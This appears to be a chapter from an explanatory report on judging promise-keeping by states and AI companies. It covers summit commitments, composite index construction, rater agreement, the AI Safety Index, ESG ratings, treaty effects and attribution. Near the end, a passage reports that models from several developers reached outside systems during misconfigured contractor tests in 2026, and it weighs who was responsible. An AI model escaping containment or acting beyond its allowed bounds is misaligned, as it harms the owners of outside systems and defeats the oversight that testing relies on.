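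International inspectors have less of a stake than governments in whether a state is found to have kept its promises. In early 2003, the American and British governments said that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Inspectors from the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who were searching the country, had found no stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. After the invasion, an American-led survey group found no stockpiles either.

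Inspectors can also be wrong, especially if a state decides what they see. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme, some of it at the same location. Politics can also affect what happens to inspectors' findings. The agency's inspectors report what they observe, but a board of 35 governments decides whether to declare a state in breach. In June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

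An entry in an arms-control record should include who made the finding, what access they had, and whether the accused state disputes it. If inspectors with wide access report no violations, that is good evidence that the state complied, though not that the treaty was the reason. A state's report of its own compliance is much weaker evidence.

### What states have promised about AI

No inspection body checks what states do with AI, and most of their promises to one another are too vague to score. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. Their promise to meet again in 2024 was the easiest to check. They also resolved to support an international network of research on AI safety, but gave no amount or date.

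The Seoul summit of May 2024 fulfilled that promise and also produced the company commitments to publish safety frameworks. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration there in favour of safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Ministers from a larger group went further and agreed to develop proposals on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, for discussion ahead of the next summit, in France.

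The Bletchley and Seoul declarations deal with civilian AI. The United States launched a separate declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. They agree, among other things, to test military AI systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an army does these things. The states also promise to release "appropriate" information about how they are carrying out the declaration, and a scorer can at least look for that.

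A scorer also needs to use the right version. The original text called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised text of November 2023, which other states endorsed, leaves that out. A year later in Lima, Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need for humans to keep control of such decisions.

The newest promises come from a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) describes plans for a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November.

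| Promise | Specific enough to score? | Outcome or evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: meet again in 2024 | Yes | Kept, in Seoul in May 2024 |
| Bletchley: support an international research network | Only loosely | Several governments launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 |
| Seoul ministers: develop proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the French summit | Yes, though governments could do it in private | Disputed: the Paris summit statement of February 2025 set no thresholds |
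| Military declaration: release appropriate information | Barely | A published account from each state |
| US–China, 2024: human control over nuclear use | No | Access to each side's command systems |
| US–China, 2026: report AI incidents | Only once the two sides define an incident | An incident that one side learns of independently |
| US–China, 2026: hold the next exchange by November | Yes | A dated confirmation from either government |

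The Seoul entry is listed as disputed rather than broken because the ministers promised to develop proposals, not to agree on thresholds, and officials may have exchanged drafts that nobody published. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement, but this was not a breach because they had not promised in Seoul to sign later statements.

The Lima statement is the most important promise in the table and the hardest to check. Neither government has let the other examine how it would order a nuclear strike, and an outsider would probably learn of a violation only after a disaster. The statement's wording is also weak, since affirming "the need" for something is not quite a promise to do it. A scorer could list the statement under the breadth of each country's commitments but should not count the absence of a known violation as a promise kept.

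The exchange due by November is much less important but far easier to score. A scorer would still have to decide whether "by November" means before the month begins or before it ends, and whether a telephone call between officials counts as an exchange. If neither government confirms a meeting, the entry should be marked as disputed, because diplomats often talk without announcing it. If they did meet on time, each country has kept an easy promise.

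## Composite indices and the noise in them

Thirty entries for six companies, or 160 scores for eight governments, are too many for a headline, so scorers often combine them into one number for each actor. Building such a composite index involves a series of choices, some of which change who ranks first. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It covers rankings of countries, but its advice also applies to companies. The handbook acknowledges that building an index depends more on the builder's craftsmanship than on agreed scientific rules.

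### Building an index

The handbook begins with a theoretical framework, a statement of what the index should measure and why its indicators belong together. A hypothetical index of promise-keeping might have three indicators: the share of tested commitments a company kept, how many days late it was on average, and the number of safety topics its commitments cover. The third indicator measures how broad the commitments are, not whether the company keeps them, so it would not fit the framework.

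Indicators can also overlap. An index that included both the share of promises a company kept and the share it broke, for example, would count the same conduct twice. The OECD therefore recommends studying how indicators correlate before combining them.

The builder then has to decide how to handle missing evidence. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents an index of how much the people affected by AI can influence its development. Mushkani calculates each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by counting unknown answers as 0, by leaving them out, and by counting them as 1. With unknown answers left out, OpenAI scored 0.32 in the pilot and Anthropic 0.20. But Mushkani had evidence on only about 40% of the indicators for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic. If the missing answers are spread evenly across the index, OpenAI's score could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.73, and Anthropic's from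 about 0.06 to 0.78. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the pilot can't show which company does better.

Indicators also need a common scale, since nobody can average percentages with days. A popular method, called min-max, gives the worst actor 0 and the best actor 1, and places the others in between. For days late, the formula is:

score = (most days late − this company's days late) / (most days late − fewest days late)

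If four companies are 0, 10, 20 and 200 days late, they score 1, 0.95, 0.90 and 0. If the index's builder leaves out the fourth company, the other three score 1, 0.5 and 0. The company that was 10 days late loses almost half its score without doing anything differently. The OECD warns that extreme values can become unintended benchmarks in this way. Fixing the ends of the scale in advance, for instance at 0 and 180 days, solves the problem, although the builder then has to justify choosing 180.

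Even with equal weights, how much an indicator counts depends on how the builder of the index divided up the subject. In the AI Safety Index, each of the six domains makes up a sixth of the total, but information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four. If reviewers treat the indicators within a domain equally, one about existential safety counts two and a half times as much as one about information sharing.

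The OECD expects political disputes over weights and describes several ways to set the weights. An index's developers can ask experts to divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, or they can ask the public. Another method, "benefit of the doubt", gives each actor the weights most favorable to it, so an actor that still ranks last can't blame the weights.

#### Averages that forgive a zero

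The builder must also choose how to combine the weighted scores. Most indices use the ordinary average, or *arithmetic mean*, which lets a high score in one area make up for a zero in another. The *geometric mean* multiplies the scores together and takes the square root if there are two, the cube root if there are three, and so on, so a zero in any area makes the result zero. The table compares two invented companies, each scored from 0 to 100.

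| | Publishes its tests | Halts dangerous training | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 0 | 50 | √(100 × 0) = 0 |
| South | 50 | 50 | 50 | √(50 × 50) = 50 |

The arithmetic mean gives the two companies the same score. Anyone who wants protection from a dangerous model would prefer South, because North's excellent test reports are of little use if it never acts on them. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index to the geometric mean in 2010 for a similar reason, so that high income could no longer fully offset poor health.

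However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to small differences near zero, so a single doubtful point can change the result a lot. If North's score for halting rises from 0 to 1, its geometric mean rises from 0 to 10.

A geometric mean is a poor choice when a zero may only mean that the scorer found no evidence. Wang and colleagues list eleven of their sixteen companies as scoring zero for protecting model weights. A geometric mean of the eight commitment scores would give all eleven a zero overall, however well they did on the other seven commitments.

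A simpler solution is to keep the arithmetic mean and set a minimum for each part. Mushkani recommends this to organisations that buy AI systems. A buyer could then reject North for its zero and still give it credit for the other parts.

#### Testing the ranking

Finally, the builder should vary these choices and see whether the ranking changes. Readers can do part of this themselves for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute publishes each company's letter grade in each domain and the number each letter stands for.

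Anthropic's letter grades are at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's are at least as good as Google DeepMind's. Judging by these grades, reweighting the domains would not change the order of the top three. No company has a lower grade than Mistral in any domain, so Mistral comes last or joint last whatever the weights. This weakens its complaint that the index is unfair to open developers, although different indicators might have helped it.

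Meta's fourth place is less secure. Meta got a D- for current harms, while Alibaba Cloud got a C-. Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta if current harms made up more than about 39% of the total and the other domains shared the rest equally. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child might reasonably give current harms that much weight.

### How often two scorers agree

These tests take the scores as given, but two people can read the same documents and score a company differently. In the White House study, the two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 cells, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call "substantial agreement".

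Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, just as two people tossing coins get the same result half the time. A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if the scorers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. About 53% of the final scores were a yes. If each scorer said yes that often, both would say yes by chance in 0.53 × 0.53 = 28% of cells, and both would say no in 0.47 × 0.47 = 22%. Chance alone would then produce about 50% agreement, so:

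kappa = (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.51

The result doesn't depend much on the assumption. If one scorer said yes 60% of the time and the other 46%, kappa would be 0.52. On a widely used scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, both values count as "moderate" agreement, and "substantial" begins at 0.61. Those labels are arbitrary, but the 75.6% figure makes the scoring look more reliable than it is, because it includes agreement expected by chance.

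The scorers disagreed on 117 cells, an average of 7.3 per company, while OpenAI beat Anthropic by a single indicator. The researchers then discussed those cells, so the final scores are probably more accurate than either scorer's first attempt, though nobody knows by how much.

The most pessimistic plausible assumption is that discussion did no better than a coin toss. Chance would then typically shift the difference between two companies by about 1.9 indicators, and only a gap of four or more would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. OpenAI is one indicator ahead of Anthropic, two ahead of Google and three ahead of Microsoft, so the study could not reliably distinguish these four companies. It could distinguish OpenAI from Amazon and Meta, which are each five indicators behind it.

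The researchers surely settled the disputed cells more accurately than chance would. But even if they got nine in ten right, the remaining errors would typically shift the difference between two companies by about 1.1 indicators, which is still more than OpenAI's lead over Anthropic.

### Rounding in the AI Safety Index

Letter grades can make a tiny change look important. In the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+. In Summer 2026 it scored 2.28 and got a C, because a C+ starts at 2.3. Google DeepMind fell further, from 2.08 to 2.01, but kept its C. The institute marked OpenAI's grade with the same downward arrow as DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek's score had fallen from 1.02 to 0.47.

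Replacing a single reviewer can move a score by 0.03. Two of the eight Winter reviewers had left by the summer, and one new reviewer had joined. For example, five people might grade OpenAI in one domain, with four giving it a C and one a B. If the reviewer who gave the B leaves and the replacement gives a C, OpenAI's overall score falls by 0.03, with no change in its behaviour or in anyone's standards.

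The grades also depend on how scores are rounded. The Future of Life Institute's published grades are consistent with rounding down, so a company receives a letter only if its score reaches that letter's value. The table shows the grades companies would receive if scores were rounded to the nearest letter instead. The last column averages the six domain letters the institute publishes for each company.

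| Company | Published score | Published grade | Nearest grade | Score from the domain letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | 0.68 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | 0.23 |
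| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.12 |

If the Future of Life Institute rounded scores to the nearest letter grade instead of rounding down, six of the nine grades would change. One of the institute's main findings is that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe, but with the nearest letter only Mistral would fail. Rounding down is a legitimate choice that many schools make, but a finding that depends on it is weak evidence about the companies. The institute's web page describes a third scale, with no pluses or minuses, on which OpenAI would have received a C in both editions.

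The last column also reverses the order of two companies. Alibaba Cloud (0.68) is ahead of Z.ai (0.57) on the domain letters, but Z.ai is ahead by 0.01 in the published scores. The two have the same letters in five domains, and in governance Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai an F, so no set of weights could put Z.ai ahead on the letters alone.

The published scores can put Z.ai ahead because each letter covers a range. An F covers any average below 0.7, so Z.ai's F in governance could be a 0.6 and Alibaba Cloud's D- a 0.7. Z.ai could then make up the difference in domains where both companies got the same letter. The published scores are the better guide because they use more information than the letters, but a gap of 0.01 is meaningless, and the institute could have called it a tie.

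Much the same happened in the Winter edition, where the letter grades put Z.ai (0.95) ahead of xAI (0.88), but the published scores put xAI ahead (1.17 to 1.12). The companies ranked fourth to eighth in that edition were all within 0.19 points of one another. In the summer, the institute reported that xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh. The fall in its score from 1.17 to 0.65 is much better evidence of a change than the loss of three places.

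### What the reviewers' grades would show

A gap of 0.03, or even 0.3, could be noise, depending on how much the reviewers disagreed. Outsiders can't calculate that disagreement from the averages, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

Suppose four reviewers grade each domain. If we guess that a reviewer's grade typically differs from the panel's average by a third of a letter, each company's overall score has a margin of error of about ±0.13. If we guess a whole letter, the margin is about ±0.40. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind would probably be real in the first case but could easily be due to chance in the second.

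Both guesses assume that a reviewer's errors in one domain are unrelated to their errors in another. If reviewers who admire a company grade it generously in every domain, the margins are wider.

The institute could publish each reviewer's grades under a code letter. Outsiders could then calculate the margins of error instead of guessing them. They could compare two companies using only reviewers who graded both, which would largely cancel out differences in strictness. They could leave out one reviewer at a time to see whether the ranking depends on a single person. Six reviewers served on both the Winter and Summer panels, so outsiders could use those six reviewers' grades to estimate how much of each change came from reviewer turnover.

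If the institute published each reviewer's grades, a company might work out who had graded it most harshly, because there are only seven reviewers and all of them are named. If this worries the institute, it could publish only the highest and lowest grade in each domain. Readers couldn't do most of these calculations with that, but they would know whether a C meant general agreement or sharp disagreement.

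### When rating agencies disagree

There are too few AI indices to show how much independent raters disagree. The AI Safety Index and the White House study share only four companies and rank them in the same order, except that Anthropic and OpenAI swap places. The closest large study is of environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which specialist agencies sell to investors who want to know how responsibly companies behave. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies.

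The correlations between pairs of ESG agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means the ratings always rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated. Some companies in the top tenth for one agency were below average for another. Agreement was lowest on governance, with an average correlation of only 0.30. This is discouraging for anyone scoring AI companies, since much of what they score is governance.

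Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, have a correlation of 0.99. Berg and colleagues point out that creditworthiness has a clear definition, the probability of default, and that accounting standards have had a century to converge. AI safety has neither advantage. Promise-keeping is easier to define than AI safety, but companies do not report on it in any standard way.

The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters, and got 0.55. By convention, even tentative conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.667. The first-round scores in the White House study also fall short, with an alpha of about 0.51 for the two scorers.

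To find out why the agencies disagreed, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and divided the disagreement into three parts.

| Source of disagreement | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by the number of court cases. |
| Scope | 38% | One agency includes lobbying and another leaves it out. |
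| Weights | 6% | Two agencies include both subjects but disagree about which matters more. |

The weights mattered least here, although critics of composite indices often object to them. Most of the disagreement was about how to measure the same thing, including some facts anyone can look up in public records. If AI indices are similar, their makers should spend less time arguing about weights and more time writing exact criteria for each indicator.

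Berg and colleagues also found a *rater effect*: an agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others. This accounted for 15% of the variation in category scores, after controlling for company and category. Reviewers who grade an AI company in several domains may do the same. Anthropic had the best score in every domain of the Winter 2025 index, either because it was better in every domain or because reviewers' good opinion of it in one domain raised its scores in the others.

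Noisy ratings can still be useful if there are several of them. Noise in a rating makes its relationship with other things, such as stock returns, look weaker than it is. *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* (Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, 2022) used other agencies' ratings to correct for the noise in each agency's own. The median estimate of the relationship with stock returns became 2.1 times as large, about what one would expect if half of the variation in a typical rating were noise. In simulations, this method worked better than averaging the ratings. It requires separate ratings of the same companies, so nobody can use it on the AI Safety Index while the individual grades stay confidential.

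Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against making all ESG raters use the same method, because that would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate and would remove the incentive to improve it. A better rule would require companies to disclose the same facts and leave raters free to judge them differently. Readers could then see whether two raters disagreed about what a company had done or about how much it mattered.

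### How the World Bank's index ended

Index scores contain accidental noise, and their makers can also come under pressure to change them. The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports, first published in 2003, ranked countries from the 2006 edition onward by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Many governments set targets for rising in the ranking and boasted when they moved up.

In August 2020 the Bank suspended the reports because of irregularities in the data. An internal review that December identified four affected countries: China in the 2018 edition, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. The irregularities raised China's rank from 85th to 78th and lowered Azerbaijan's from 28th to 34th.

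The Bank then commissioned an investigation from the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in September 2021. The investigators concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and aides to its president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed staff to improve China's position while the Bank was seeking its members' support for a capital increase. According to the report, staff first considered changing the method, for example by including data from Hong Kong, and then changed some of China's answers. The Bank ended *Doing Business* the month the report came out. Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, denied any wrongdoing, and the Fund's board kept her on after reviewing the allegations.

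The changes raised China's score by less than one point out of 100, but China gained seven places because countries in the middle of the table had such similar scores. When published ranks depend on such small gaps, a government can gain a lot from a change that hardly anyone would notice.

The Bank had published its data and methods for years, but outsiders couldn't see when staff changed an answer before publication. An index maker should therefore also keep a dated record of every change to a score, including the reason and who approved it. The Bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024. It provides detailed data and separate scores for different subjects, but no overall ranking that governments could try to improve their place in.

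AI companies have less influence over the Future of Life Institute than governments have over the World Bank, which they own. But the companies can refuse to answer its questionnaire, and evaluators who work inside a company depend on its continued cooperation. Governments may start using an AI index to decide who gets contracts, which would give companies much more reason to press for a better score.

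### The minimum to ask of an index

Readers should not rely on a composite index unless its makers provide a range for each score, a test of different weights, and the underlying data. The range should reflect both disagreement among raters and missing evidence, and the makers should give ranks as ranges too. For example, under the pessimistic assumption about disputed cells, OpenAI's rank in the White House study would be "first to fourth".

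An index's makers can test its weights by recalculating the ranking thousands of times with different plausible weights and reporting how often each actor changes rank. The table shows what three indices of AI companies offer.

| Index | Range for each score | Test of different weights | Underlying data |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House study (Wang and colleagues) | Only an agreement rate for all the scores together | Readers can do their own | Every final score, with a reason and sources |
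| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | None | Readers can vary the weights of domains but not of indicators | The evidence, but not the reviewers' grades |
| AI Pluralism Index (Mushkani) | A lower and an upper limit, based on missing evidence | Recalculates the ranking with one part left out at a time | Scores, links to evidence and the code |

An index maker who can provide only one of the three should provide the data, including each rater's separate scores, because other people can then work out the ranges and test the weights themselves.

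## Misattribution: what caused the conduct, and whose it was

When a company tests a model as it promised, people often conclude that it acted in good faith and will do so again. That conclusion depends on more than the kept promise:

1. The company did what it had promised.
2. Doing it was costly.
3. The company could have done otherwise.
4. The company would not have done it without the promise.
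5. So the company kept its word when it had a reason not to, which is evidence of good faith.

Most scorers check only the first premise. If the fourth is false, the company may still be careful, but its conduct is evidence of its habits, not of whether its promises can be relied on. Similarly, a broken promise does not by itself show bad faith, because the actor may have been unable to keep it or may have misunderstood it.

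### Cheap promises

By the early 1990s, many scholars of international law had concluded that states usually keep their treaties even when nobody punishes violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with a story about a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

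Because states choose their treaties, Downs and colleagues want to know a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe depth directly, so they suggest comparing the treaty's terms with the situation when states signed it, or with the trend beforehand.

By this standard, some famous agreements were shallow. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The next one allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. A treaty's requirements can also be too weak to solve the problem it addresses. Members of the whaling convention fully respected its quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

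Downs and colleagues use a simple model to explain why deep treaties need enforcement. Two states each have tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. The larger the agreed cut, the more either state could gain by cheating, and that gain grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, the threat of suspending the treaty for two rounds is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. Even the threat of ending it forever can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

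The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic warheads by 40% are counterexamples, because they were deep and had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues discount them because the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the old trend could no longer be used to predict what the Soviet government would have done without the treaties. They may be right, but this makes their theory harder to refute, because one can usually find some upheaval that might explain a deep treaty without enforcement.

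Scorers should record how far each promise went beyond what the actor was already doing when it made the promise. A company's promise to continue an existing testing programme, for example, is shallow.

### Did the promise make a difference?

The best-known attempt to separate the effect of a promise from the reasons for making it concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A country that accepts Article VIII must let its residents obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current transactions. Members can join the Fund without accepting it. Once they accept, they can't formally withdraw their acceptance, but the Fund rarely punishes violations.

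Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that accepting Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement changes what governments do, because investors will think worse of a government that breaks a legal commitment than of one that only changes its policy. She estimated that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

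von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed her data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Each entry is one country in one year:

| | Country-years | With restrictions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had signed | 1,354 | 350 | 26% |
| Had not signed | 1,746 | 1,326 | 76% |

The raw gap of 50 points can't be the effect of signing, because the countries that signed were already different. The Fund usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Beginning about four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. During those years they already behaved much like signatories.

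Simmons had adjusted for measurable differences, such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans. But a government's enthusiasm for free markets could make it both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments, and no dataset records enthusiasm. von Stein's model has two parts:

tendency to sign = measured factors + *u*

tendency to restrict = measured factors + *e*

Here *u* and *e* stand for all the factors missing from the data. If governments with a high *u* tend to have a low *e*, comparing signatories with non-signatories exaggerates the treaty's effect. Von Stein estimated the second equation separately for the two groups and found that the correlation between *u* and *e* was −0.53 for signatories and −0.34 for non-signatories, though the non-signatory result could have been due to chance.

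After this correction, signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Von Stein attributed between 31% and 95% of the usual estimate to selection. On her account, Article VIII mainly screens countries. Joining takes enough effort to put off governments that don't intend to comply, so investors can learn something from a signature even if it doesn't change the government's behaviour.

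#### The reply

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that means to comply when it signs may later be tempted not to, and having signed gives it a reason to resist. They added that if a government lifts restrictions before signing in order to prepare for the treaty, the treaty may have caused that change too.

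They also found faults in von Stein's statistics. One of her variables identified countries that had already signed, so the model could "predict" their signatures almost perfectly, and the method has no valid solution when that happens. When they reran her model with the correlations set to zero, which assumes no hidden selection, the effect a year after the last restriction was 16.4 points, compared with 12.9 when the model allowed for hidden selection. Most of the drop from 27 points therefore came from her other choices, especially how she accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions.

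Simmons and Hopkins preferred *matching*. They took 66 countries that signed and looked for non-signatories that had restricted payments equally often in the previous four years. They also matched on signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. They found partners for 42 to 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their partners to restrict payments, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

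That interval is wide, and matching can't remove differences that nobody measured. It also can't settle why governments changed their policies when they signed. In one of the matched samples, about two-thirds of the future signatories still had restrictions the year before they signed, and the Fund generally did not let a country sign while it had them. Many of these governments must therefore have decided to lift their restrictions at about the time they signed. The non-signatories they were matched with had behaved the same way until then but may never have made that decision. The change can be credited to the treaty if the governments lifted restrictions in order to sign, but not if they had decided to lift them anyway.

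Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, returned to the dispute with a model that allows for hidden factors but makes weaker assumptions about them. They concluded that both sides were partly right, because Article VIII both screens countries and constrains them, though the constraint is weaker than Simmons first estimated and lasts much longer. This seems the best current answer, but it covers only one article of one treaty.

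#### The White House commitments

No one did a comparable analysis of the promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Wang and colleagues could not tell which practices the companies had adopted because of their promises, and they want future reports to describe what changed. They warn that a company can appear to take significant action by making a public commitment, even if it has changed nothing.

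The study used an AI search tool to look for what each company had done since the beginning of 2023. Apple could therefore have earned a point for a practice it adopted in early 2023, about eighteen months before it made the corresponding promise. This is a reasonable way to find out what companies do, but it can't show what their promises achieved.

The earliest signatories' higher scores are ambiguous in the same way as the IMF figures. The White House may have influenced those companies more, or it may have first approached companies that already did most of what it wanted.

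### Could the actor have done otherwise?

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states often break treaties without having decided to. The wording may be unclear, the state may lack the money or staff to do what it promised, or social and economic conditions may have changed. Officials also follow rules by default, because they don't have time to keep reconsidering whether each treaty is still worth following, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade their colleagues.

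If this is right, governments can remedy most breaches by clarifying the wording, paying for training and sharing information about what each of them is doing. Downs writes in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that supporters of this "managerial" approach consider formal enforcement provisions almost irrelevant.

Downs and colleagues accept that such cases exist but deny that they account for most serious breaches. Their main example is the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships in the 1920s and 1930s. The treaty didn't define terms such as "naval base", which left room for honest confusion about Japan's fortifications in the Pacific. But Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20% heavier than they had announced. Neither lacked the capacity to comply, since a country that can build an oversized cruiser can also build a smaller one. Japan also often concealed its violations,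 which suggests it knew what the treaty required.

GATT, the postwar trade agreement, provides less dramatic examples, including American quotas on sugar and Japanese limits on imported beef and citrus. Governments adopted these measures to please particular voters and industries, and training would not have removed that motive.

Both sides have chosen convenient examples, and no one has a random sample of breaches with reliable evidence of motive, so each case needs its own evidence. An actor that wants to comply but can't has good reason to say so early, ask for help and accept inspections, so concealment suggests unwillingness. The actor's conduct once the obstacle has gone is also evidence. If a company blames a missed security deadline on a shortage of engineers, hires fifty and then misses the next deadline, the shortage becomes a less likely explanation for the first miss.

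Companies have much more control over their capacity to keep a promise than a poor country does. An AI developer that can't finish its safety tests before a launch could usually have hired more testers or launched later. Making a promise without checking that it can be kept is also a fault, though a different one from deceit. And a company that drafts its own promise has less excuse for unclear wording than a state that had to negotiate every clause with a hundred other states.

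### Which promises get tested

Chayes and Chayes doubt that anyone can measure how often states comply in general. They ask how Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should be weighed against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. A scorer can partly avoid this problem by counting only occasions that tested a commitment, but whatever brings those occasions about may also make either compliance or breach more likely.

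With alliances, the aggressor chooses, which is why wars probably test mostly weak ones. Invented numbers show how large the bias can be. Suppose there are 200 alliances, half of them strong and half weak:

| | Alliances | Attacked | Chance that the ally would fight | Allies that fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Weak | 100 | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| All | 200 | 50 | 60% | 21 |

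On average, an ally would fight in 60% of cases, but the recorded rate is 21 out of 50, or 42%. If aggressors get better at recognising strong alliances and attack only the 40 weak ones, the recorded rate falls to 12 out of 40, or 30%, although no ally has become less reliable. Something like this might explain part of the fall in alliance fulfilment after 1945, but we can't tell how much from the war record alone.

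The bias for AI companies probably runs in the opposite direction. An aggressor looks for the promise most likely to fail, whereas a company can often avoid testing its weakest promises by withdrawing them or by deciding that a model falls just below a threshold. If a company has ten easy promises it would always keep and ten hard ones it would keep half the time, it would keep 75% on average if all twenty were tested. If only eight easy promises and two hard ones are tested, its recorded rate will be 90% on average.

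Even governments rarely face hard tests of whether they keep their commitments. According to Chayes and Chayes, the political scientist Robert Keohane searched two hundred years of American foreign relations and identified only forty interesting cases in which a commitment was inconvenient and there was a serious question of whether to honour it. By another count they cite, the United States made 10,189 treaties and other international agreements between 1789 and 1979. Keohane was not trying to list every hard case, but even if he missed nine out of ten, we would learn little from the large majority of those agreements about how the country acts when a commitment is inconvenient.

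### Whose act was it?

#### The suspension of Fable 5

In 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. Someone who only compared lists of available models from before and after the order would see that Fable 5 was gone, but not why. They might wrongly praise Anthropic for withdrawing a risky product, or blame it for abandoning customers who relied on the model.

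The suspension therefore shouldn't count as a voluntary pause by Anthropic, and lifting the order shouldn't count as Anthropic ending one. If Anthropic had promised customers uninterrupted access, the scorer would have to check whether the promise made an exception for government orders, as such terms commonly do. While the order kept the model offline, the scorer also couldn't see what Anthropic would have done by itself, so any promise to withdraw the model in certain circumstances would be untested.

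Anthropic was still responsible for its own conduct around the order, such as how quickly it complied and whether it gave customers an accurate explanation. A company can also share responsibility for an order if it lobbied for it or prompted it by breaking a rule. The order itself belongs on the government's record, judged by whether the law authorised it and whether anyone could challenge it.

#### Tests that a contractor misconfigured

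In 2026, models from several developers reached outside systems during tests that a contractor had misconfigured. The developers could argue that they had hired a specialist and that the mistake was the specialist's. The number of developers affected supports this argument, since a shared contractor is a more likely explanation than several companies becoming careless at once.

But a company that has promised to keep its models contained during testing is still responsible for keeping that promise when it hires a contractor to run the test. Otherwise companies would have a reason to outsource their riskiest tests. The company can also inspect the contractor's work. And it trained the model, which would have done less harm if it had stayed within its instructions even when a barrier was missing.

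It seems right to hold both responsible, the contractor for the faulty set-up and each developer for its choice of contractor, its supervision, its model's behaviour and any promise of containment it failed to keep. Whether a developer kept its promise depends on the wording. A promise that no model will reach outside systems is broken when one does, but a promise to take reasonable precautions may have been kept if the developer checked the set-up and the fault was hard to spot. A developer that promised only to test its models may have broken no promise, although outsiders still bore the consequences.

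A scorer should also avoid counting one mistake as several independent failures. If a contractor's misconfiguration affects three developers, it is strong evidence about the contractor and much weaker evidence about each developer. Differences in the developers' own conduct are better evidence about them. Suppose one noticed within an hour and told the owners of the affected system, while another found out months later. The contractor's mistake was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference.

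#### New leaders and parent companies

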